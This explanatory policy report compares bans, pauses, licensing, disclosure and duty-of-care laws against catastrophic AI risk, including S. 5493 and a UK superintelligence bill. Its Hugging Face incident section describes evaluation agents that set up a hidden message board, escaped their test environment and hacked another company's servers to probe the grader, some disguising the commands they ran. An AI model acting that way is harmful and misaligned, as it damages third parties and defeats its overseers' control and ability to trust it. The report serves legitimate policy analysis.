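# Laws against catastrophic AI risk: development bans, pauses and duties of care compared

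## What is frontier AI risk, and what can a law do about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer is the company or person that trains such a model, not one that only uses it. Legislators worry that a frontier model will cause, or help someone cause, catastrophic harm, meaning mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI.

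No catastrophe on that scale has happened yet, so lawmakers have to decide how far to act on warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to a catastrophe.

### From training run to release

A law on frontier AI has to apply to something a developer does, and it could do so at several stages of development. The *International AI Safety Report* lists six. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months. Post-training refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a task.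 Developers test the model repeatedly during this stage. System integration then adds components such as web access, filters that block harmful requests, and software that turns the model into an agent able to pursue a goal over many steps. Developers then deploy the system and, in the last stage, monitor and update it.

Pre-training is the easiest stage for regulators to detect because it takes so much hardware. This is why some laws use a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a disclosure law from 2025, sets the number at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

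Product law usually starts to apply when a product reaches the market. A developer can release a model through an app or a paid connection, which it can later shut off, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that first applies after such a release misses the best chance to control the model.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company after training and before release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that this stage matters because staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and may let a model change company code or start new training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers see none of this. The law covers this stage unevenly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use but don't define "extensively",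 the word that determines when their rules on it apply. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provided for enforcement only once a system went outside the company. Kwon and Casper think the wording of the EU AI Act suggests that it covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether it does as one of the most challenging questions about the Act.

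### The harms legislators have in mind

General-purpose AI models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice build a biological weapon. It is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use these systems in their operations.

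Loss of control, the most disputed of the harms, means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same experts, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers all of these in one definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer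 or user.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems that OpenAI used to measure how dangerous its models might be. OpenAI had left off the filters that block hacking in its public products to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

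According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started on May 12, when an agent in training left a note in Artifactory, a service through which otherwise isolated agents could install software. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the service became a message board. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what the board was or what it meant. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which unintentionally wiped the board, and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents had a new board.

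On July 10 an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. Over the next two days agents used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they collected more credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but not whose. OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, when agents were already deep in the company's internal network. Two days later OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

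OpenAI first thought the agents had broken in to get the test answers. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scoring system worked. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that some agents also disguised the commands they had run, on what METR considered a small scale. OpenAI's later review similarly found that most of the agents already had the answer but believed the grader would also check how they had got it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

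By California's measure, the damage was small. Hugging Face found that a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials had been accessed, but found no tampering with its public models. The incident was also not a full loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the runs and locked the model away. It is awkward for lawmakers because it happened during a safety test, before any release, with a model no customer would ever use. A law that required such tests without setting terms for containing them would have required the kind of test that went wrong.

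Fault is also in dispute. Sen. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who opened a Senate investigation, calls OpenAI "reckless" for continuing the tests after it had detected rogue behavior. METR mainly examined the week of July 7 to 13 and did not establish when the company knew about the behavior, which a court would have to determine under a duty of care.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Meta later reported a breach too (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced their bill two days after it (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). In September, Sen. Bernie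 Sanders, a Vermont independent, cited the attack when he announced a far more drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### Five legal tools

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. A pause, or moratorium, stops an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. The same bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would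 halt construction of new data centers until legislation safeguards the public from AI's dangers.

Under an approval (or licensing) law, a developer needs the government's permission to train or release each model. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this permission for releases, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A disclosure law lets the developer decide but requires it to publish its safety plans or report its incidents. SB 53 works this way, as do many of the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

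A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. The developer chooses its own precautions, but a court can later find them inadequate. California's legislature passed such a duty for AI developers in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Strict liability is a related rule that makes developers pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.

Few bills use only one tool. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would combine disclosure with a possible pause. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before they are deployed, whether inside or outside the company.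 It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

| Tool | When the law acts | Exact rule or general standard | Example and its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Before harm | A flat rule, though its reach depends on how the law defines the forbidden system | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced bill) |
| Pause | Before harm | A rule if it ends on a date, closer to a standard if it ends when AI is "safe" | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (introduced bill) |
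| Approval | Before harm | Often a rule for who must apply and a standard for who passes | MONITOR Act (introduced bill) |
| Disclosure | Before harm for safety plans, afterwards for incident reports | Mostly rules, such as reporting deadlines | SB 53 (enacted) |
| Duty of care | Mostly after harm | A standard | SB 1047 (vetoed) |

### Before harm or after it

Before-harm control imposes requirements and prohibitions on developers before anyone is hurt, and developers can be punished for a breach even if it causes no harm. Other dangerous industries are already regulated this way. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit detailed trial protocols before testing. The approach is attractive for AI because no later remedy can undo mass death. But officials must judge the danger in advance, and the *International AI Safety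 Report* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. A regulator can therefore block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

After-harm control applies once the facts of a harm are known. On September 29, 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Hawley described the more usual idea of liability at a Senate hearing the day after the suit was filed: "if you break it, you pay for it." Two bills would give victims of hacking by AI agents a right to sue the agents' developers and operators (Crowell & Moring,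 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Liability can help prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. The distinction between acting before harm and acting after it can also be unclear, because a duty of care binds the developer from the first day, and a statute can let officials sue over an unreasonable risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

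### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 60 is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. As described in HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the AI Kill Switch Act contains both. The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and would give those companies 15 days to report an incident. Anyone can apply these rules by checking a company's accounts and the dates. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order action proportionate to an incident, up to a full shutdown. This is a standard, because what is proportionate depends on the case.

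Rules let a developer know what the law requires before it spends money on a model, but they become outdated quickly in AI. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, and a threshold for training compute does not count computing done during use. Developers can also cheaply give a small model much of a larger model's ability by training it on the larger model's outputs. So a model trained with well under 10^26 operations may come to do what only models above that threshold could do when the legislature set it.

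A standard adapts better, because reasonable care can require more next year than it does now. But it also creates uncertainty, and until a court or agency rules on the matter, the developer in practice decides whether it has complied. Kwon and Casper point to an example in Europe, where a developer must reassess certain models after a "material" change in their capabilities and decides for itself which changes are material.

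### The political position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but neither majority has the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19 that the country opposes "robust regulation" of AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would leave more room for a domestic law. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Congress has no clear consensus on what a binding law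 should contain or whether it should override state laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

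## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

In September 2026, legislators introduced two bills to ban superintelligence, one in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament. Neither has become law. Both bills would outlaw a kind of system that no company is known to have built. They would also restrict research that companies are doing today, because it might lead to such a system.

### From a statement to two bills

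In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed it. So did people outside the field as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry.

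The Statement did not specify a regulator, a penalty, or who would judge whether scientists agreed and the public had consented. British parliamentarians took up the idea within months. On January 29, 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI then wrote a bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on September 8. Sanders and Casar had announced their own proposed ban five days earlier, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for one, according to Axios.

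Neither bill kept the Statement's two conditions. Sanders and Casar describe their ban as permanent, and ControlAI's draft has no procedure for lifting the prohibition. A legislature can always repeal its own laws, but under a "permanent" ban developers would have to wait for a new statute, however strong the scientific consensus became.

### The American bill

Two versions of the American proposal are in circulation. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill they unveiled on September 23, now numbered S. 5493, covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the sponsors' release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Much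 of the early criticism was of the September 3 version.

S. 5493 would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The traits include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Other advanced systems would face a pause and then an approval regime.

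The ban would cover more than training a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence as forbidden acts. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quoting the text, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, "either internally or externally". Covering internal deployment would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since the model behind most of that attack never left OpenAI. The ban on possession matters because a trained model is a set of files, and someone can hold a copy without having trained anything. The ban on funding appears to cover investors.

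The ban on superintelligence would apply to any "person or entity", whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only large companies. A small laboratory could therefore break the ban, though only a handful of companies now have the hardware to come close to doing so.

The pause would begin at once and apply only to advanced models that meet certain technical requirements. Casar told reporters that it would not stop all AI. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would not require a finding that AI had become safe. A president could try to end the pause early by issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished.

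After the pause, a developer would submit a plan to the department before starting work on a covered model and would need final approval before releasing it. The department, a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems from development to use. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company might therefore be able to keep a precursor system by removing those capabilities, but it would have to destroy a superintelligent one.

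Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve to be taken seriously but objects to giving one federal agency so much power over the technology, and warns of politicization. The worry is reasonable, and it applies to weak enforcement as well as overreach. The president nominates the head of a cabinet department, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Under such a president, the department might enforce the ban weakly, or only against companies out of favor.

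Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' releases apply this penalty to "persons" in general. According to Tom's Guide, the bill as introduced covers only certain decision-makers at companies, and individuals outside them, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness is a lower bar than intent, so a prosecutor would only have to prove, roughly, that an executive knew of a serious risk and went ahead.

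For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), which worked from the September 3 summary, describes this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes the penalty in the introduced bill as loss of authorization to operate, along with possible forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets. The two penalties may have much the same effect on a company that only does AI. They would differ greatly for Google or Meta, because dissolution would destroy a search engine or a social network along with the AI laboratory. Dissolution might also be hard to impose, since a court or department would hesitate to close a company on which millions of people depend.

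Some employees at AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It was still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### The British bill

The UK bill relies on criminal law and contains no general pause, new department or approval regime. ControlAI's published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it an offence to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. Intentionally deploying or operating such a system would also be an offence. The prohibitions would bind individuals, companies, partnerships and other associations. They would also bind the Crown, meaning the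 government itself, so a defence laboratory would have no exemption.

Most of the practical effect would come from the bill's rules on three "precursors" to superintelligence:

- **Computing power.** The home secretary could designate major suppliers of AI computing, who would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.
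- **Dangerous skills.** The draft names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data and by not rewarding the behaviour in training.
- **Automated AI research.** The draft would prohibit this outright. Anyone who intentionally pursued the goal of having AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own would face the same penalties as someone who developed superintelligence.

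The rules on skills could work much like a pause. Under the draft, deliberately and materially improving one of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and a beneficial aim is no defence. A company would appear to commit the main offence if it trained a model to break into networks autonomously to find weaknesses before criminals did.

Developers could also be convicted over accidental improvements. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that there was a substantial risk and that the developer ignored it or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a developer's work has led to a material improvement in one of the skills. New frontier models have usually been better at hacking than their predecessors, so this presumption would often apply. A developer could still avoid conviction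 by showing that it acted reasonably, and following the official precautions would help. But the court would have to consider the developer's own precautions only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence, and could disregard those meant to manage one after it exists.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. For a company it is a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. The draft does not provide for dissolving a company. After a conviction, the court would have to order that everything relevant to the offence be forfeited and destroyed, including model weights, training data, code, hardware, research records and all copies, except what investigators needed as evidence.

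Employees could also be guilty. The draft treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and for developers who report accidents, so that this liability does not encourage concealment.

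The home secretary would get strong powers to act before any conviction. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model while forbidding the developer to watch or record the test, which would make it harder to train later models to pass. The home secretary could suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that someone had broken or was likely to break the law. Even without a breach, the home secretary could use an emergency power to order a developer to stop for up to six months if one of the four skills approached a level that threatened national security, and could renew the order after reporting the reasons to Parliament.

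The offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not other countries passed similar laws, though ministers would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

None of this is likely to happen through Sobel's bill. It is a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law because they get too little parliamentary time and lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable. Private members' bills have priority on only 13 Fridays in a session, and the MPs who come top of a ballot get first claim on those. Opponents can often stop a bill by talking until the sitting ends, because at least 100 MPs must vote to close a debate and many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. These obstacles mostly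 disappear if the government supports a bill.

Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day Sobel's bill was introduced that the government would not back the ban, but was exploring narrower measures on national security. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel presents the bill as a way to make the government face the threat, and wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

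### The case for a ban, and where it is weakest

The argument for prohibition is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the harm would be irreversible, and limits adopted later would come too late.

Most safety law improves through accidents. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why and the legislature changes the rules. That requires a government that still functions afterwards, and both bills target systems that could overpower one. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to copy itself and resist being shut down. Some people who build AI share this concern. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

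But a severe outcome is not necessarily a probable one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry who favors regulating it, makes a version of this objection. He complains that the proposal dwells on hypothetical dangers, such as an AI that plans to disempower humanity, and neglects present ones. The summer's break-ins weaken his complaint a little, though they were far less serious than the overthrow of a government.

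Irreversibility counts against a ban as well as for it. Marcus thinks a permanent, unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind, and a country that has lost its lead to an authoritarian rival may never get it back. If both banning and not banning carry irreversible risks, it is usually sensible to buy time and keep options open, which supports a long pause better than a permanent ban.

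The premise about control is the best supported. Sobel said that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligence under human control, and the developers have nearly conceded this. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI promising to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic promising to pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise, and they present their bill as a way to hold the companies to it.

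Marcus objects to a ban that only an act of Congress could undo, and his objection is hard to answer. Nobody in 2026 knows how to control superintelligence, which is a reason not to build it yet but not a reason to forbid it forever. He accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, and he has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. Instead of the ban, he recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would allow more capable systems "only if and when" their developers could show an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Work on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier could continue.

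This is close to the Statement's first condition, with an authority to judge whether a developer has met it. One clear advantage over both bills is that a company that solved the control problem could proceed, which would give it a commercial reason to work on that problem. Under a permanent ban, the company would earn nothing from the same breakthrough unless the legislature changed the law.

The weakness of Aguirre's wording is that somebody has to decide what counts as high assurance. Marcus calls the Sanders-Casar proposal naive about the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities, but the test he prefers would need measurements at least as good. An authority under pressure from companies, or from a president in a race with China, could approve a system it did not understand. A supporter of the ban can reasonably answer that Congress is slower and harder to capture than an agency, and that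 slowness is an advantage for this decision. Aguirre's version also drops the Statement's second condition, so the public would have no say beyond its influence on the authority.

The claim that later limits would come too late depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, they might become uncontrollable before a legislature could respond. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. That increase is significant, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which is a more concrete warning that people may respond too slowly.

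*It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) argues that existing law is enough. Prosecutors would apply the laws on fraud, hacking and theft to AI, and legislators would fill any gaps with narrow rules. This works for ordinary crimes but not for the catastrophe a ban is meant to prevent, because prosecution starts after the harm, and a catastrophe could leave no state able to prosecute.

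Raus is more persuasive about other countries. If China kept developing AI, an American ban would not prevent superintelligence, and it would leave the United States without the best models for its own cyberdefense. Casar has acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons and that Trump could negotiate with Xi Jinping over AI. He may be right, but the domestic ban in his bill would take effect even without such a deal.

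If speed is as great a danger as the sponsors think, the law has to act before superintelligence exists. A ban would do that, but so would a pause or an approval regime that applied early enough in development. Together, the three premises make a strong case for stopping now and for putting the burden of proof on the developer. Justifying a permanent stop would also require arguing that no future evidence of safety could be trusted, which neither set of sponsors has done.

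Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears are reluctant to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. In a later interview, released on November 11, Casar proposed a smaller goal for the new Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable AI systems with little or no human work. He suggested that it might attract Republican votes. Its drafters would have to start almost from scratch, because S. 5493 mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

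## Can a statute define the AI it bans?

The lack of a definition for recursive self-improvement is part of a wider problem. A criminal ban must let developers know in advance what is illegal, but nobody is known to have built the system that legislators want to forbid. Drafters have tried four kinds of test: how a system compares with human ability, whether it could defeat human authorities, whether it shows listed warning signs, and how many arithmetic operations were used to train it. The operation count is by far the clearest test, but it is a poor guide to danger.

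Three cases help to compare them. The first is a current frontier model that does part of its developer's research. Such models are now common. Barrett (2026) reported in September, in *AI is now building its own successor*, that two leading laboratories had disclosed within a week that AI was increasingly building its next version. The second is a scientific model that beats every human at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and can do nothing else. The third is a small model that a developer has distilled from a large one by training it on the large model's outputs.

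| Line | Frontier model doing research | Superhuman model for one science | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans (September 3) | Arguably covered | Not covered | Covered if its abilities are broad enough |
| Exceeds humans (September 23) | Depends on which humans | Not covered | Depends on which humans |
| Could defeat human authorities (UK bill) | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
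| Has one precursor trait (S. 5493) | Covered | Covered if it helps design weapons | Covered if it keeps a trait |
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Depends on the training run | Usually not covered | Not covered |

### Better than which human?

Sanders and Casar, the American sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On September 3, they defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. By September 23, the definition was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the release reprinted by Orlando Advocate.

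Both changes narrow the ban. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that models already on the market were illegal, because a model can match people at programming, translation and law exams without surpassing the best of them at any. The ban now covers a model only if it outperforms people in most domains, rather than matching them in many.

But the new wording does not specify which people the AI is compared with, as older definitions did. The Future of Life Institute's petition refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In the 1960s the mathematician I.J. Good described a machine that could surpass "any man, however clever". By these standards, a system stays legal as long as some experts can still beat it at a fair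 number of tasks. If the comparison is with an average adult, a current frontier model may already be illegal, since it knows more law, medicine and chemistry than most people.

The word "most" is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed list of domains to count. A court could treat mathematics as one domain or as dozens. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's test as most domains "or tasks", which would make the count even harder.

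Raus objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. That is a fair criticism of the current wording, but a drafter could fix part of the problem. Under patent law, an invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. An AI statute could similarly compare models with the median professional and have a regulator publish a list of tests. Developers would know whether the ban covered their models, but they would also have a reason to make those models do badly on the tests.

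The second part of the American definition does not depend on general intelligence. The September 3 summary covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The September 23 release refers to destroying or disempowering humanity and to overthrowing the government, but omits undermining it. This is sensible, because a model that writes political propaganda could arguably undermine a government.

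Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks this part could cover a narrow model that designs a pathogen. This seems unlikely if, as the Los Angeles Times reports, the bill requires an ability to "plan and execute" the destruction, because someone else would have to make and release the pathogen.

The definition in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 requires both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. The autonomy requirement would exclude a protein model that only answers queries. A looser definition is also workable in this bill, because its main use is to set what a government testing program studies. Misjudging whether a system meets the definition could send someone to prison under S. 5493, but here it would waste some of the program's time.

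### The power to defeat a government

The British bill does not compare intelligence at all. It defines a superintelligent system as one "which can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The authorities must be acting "in the exercise of their functions", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

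A definition based on a system's power to defeat the authorities is closer to what people fear about superintelligence. It doesn't depend on whether the system writes good poetry or how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) it has. A narrow scientific model would fall outside the definition even if it could design a pathogen, because the damage would not come from defeating the authorities. A small distilled model would be covered only if it had that power, which seems unlikely today.

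The frontier model is a harder case. OpenAI's agents defeated the security of two private companies in July, but they did not disable a public authority. But some of the bill's verbs are broad. A model that helps a smuggler avoid customs has helped to "circumvent" an authority, and it is legal only because the bill also requires serious damage to national security. As models get better at hacking, prosecutors could plausibly argue that a model had met that requirement too.

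Whether a system meets the definition also depends on facts outside the model. A system might overwhelm a government with poor cyberdefenses but not one with good defenses, and a hundred thousand copies might be dangerous even if a single copy is harmless. A developer cannot be sure of these facts before training.

Testing is difficult even after a system is built. An inspector can't test whether a system could overthrow the government by letting it try, so they would have to rely on simulations. The system might recognize these as tests, and if it could deceive the authorities, it could probably deceive the inspector too.

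### Six warning signs

S. 5493 addresses the problem by covering systems before they become superintelligent. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, any one of which is enough to make a system illegal. The first, as quoted by Reason, is a "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Others include hacking, deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The British bill uses "precursor" more broadly, to include resources such as computing power.

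In November, Reason argued that this list already covers models in use. It cited the sponsors' September release, which stated that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are true, the leading laboratories are developing systems that the bill would outlaw.

The argument is convincing about hacking. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. It is less convincing about research. Reason points out that "greatly" qualifies "accelerate" but not "automate", so a model could meet the test by automating research without speeding it up much. But a court could read "automate the process" to mean the whole process. A model that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions would then not meet the test, because it automates only part of the process. This hardly matters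 for the frontier model, because its hacking ability would be enough.

The deception trait could cover many more systems, since any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive humans. If a court read the term that broadly, the ban would cover almost every conversational model, including many small ones. The distilled model would be illegal if it kept any listed trait, and so would a copy on someone's laptop, because the bill also bans possession. A protein model would probably be legal unless it could help design a biological weapon, and a weather model would be legal however far it surpassed human forecasters.

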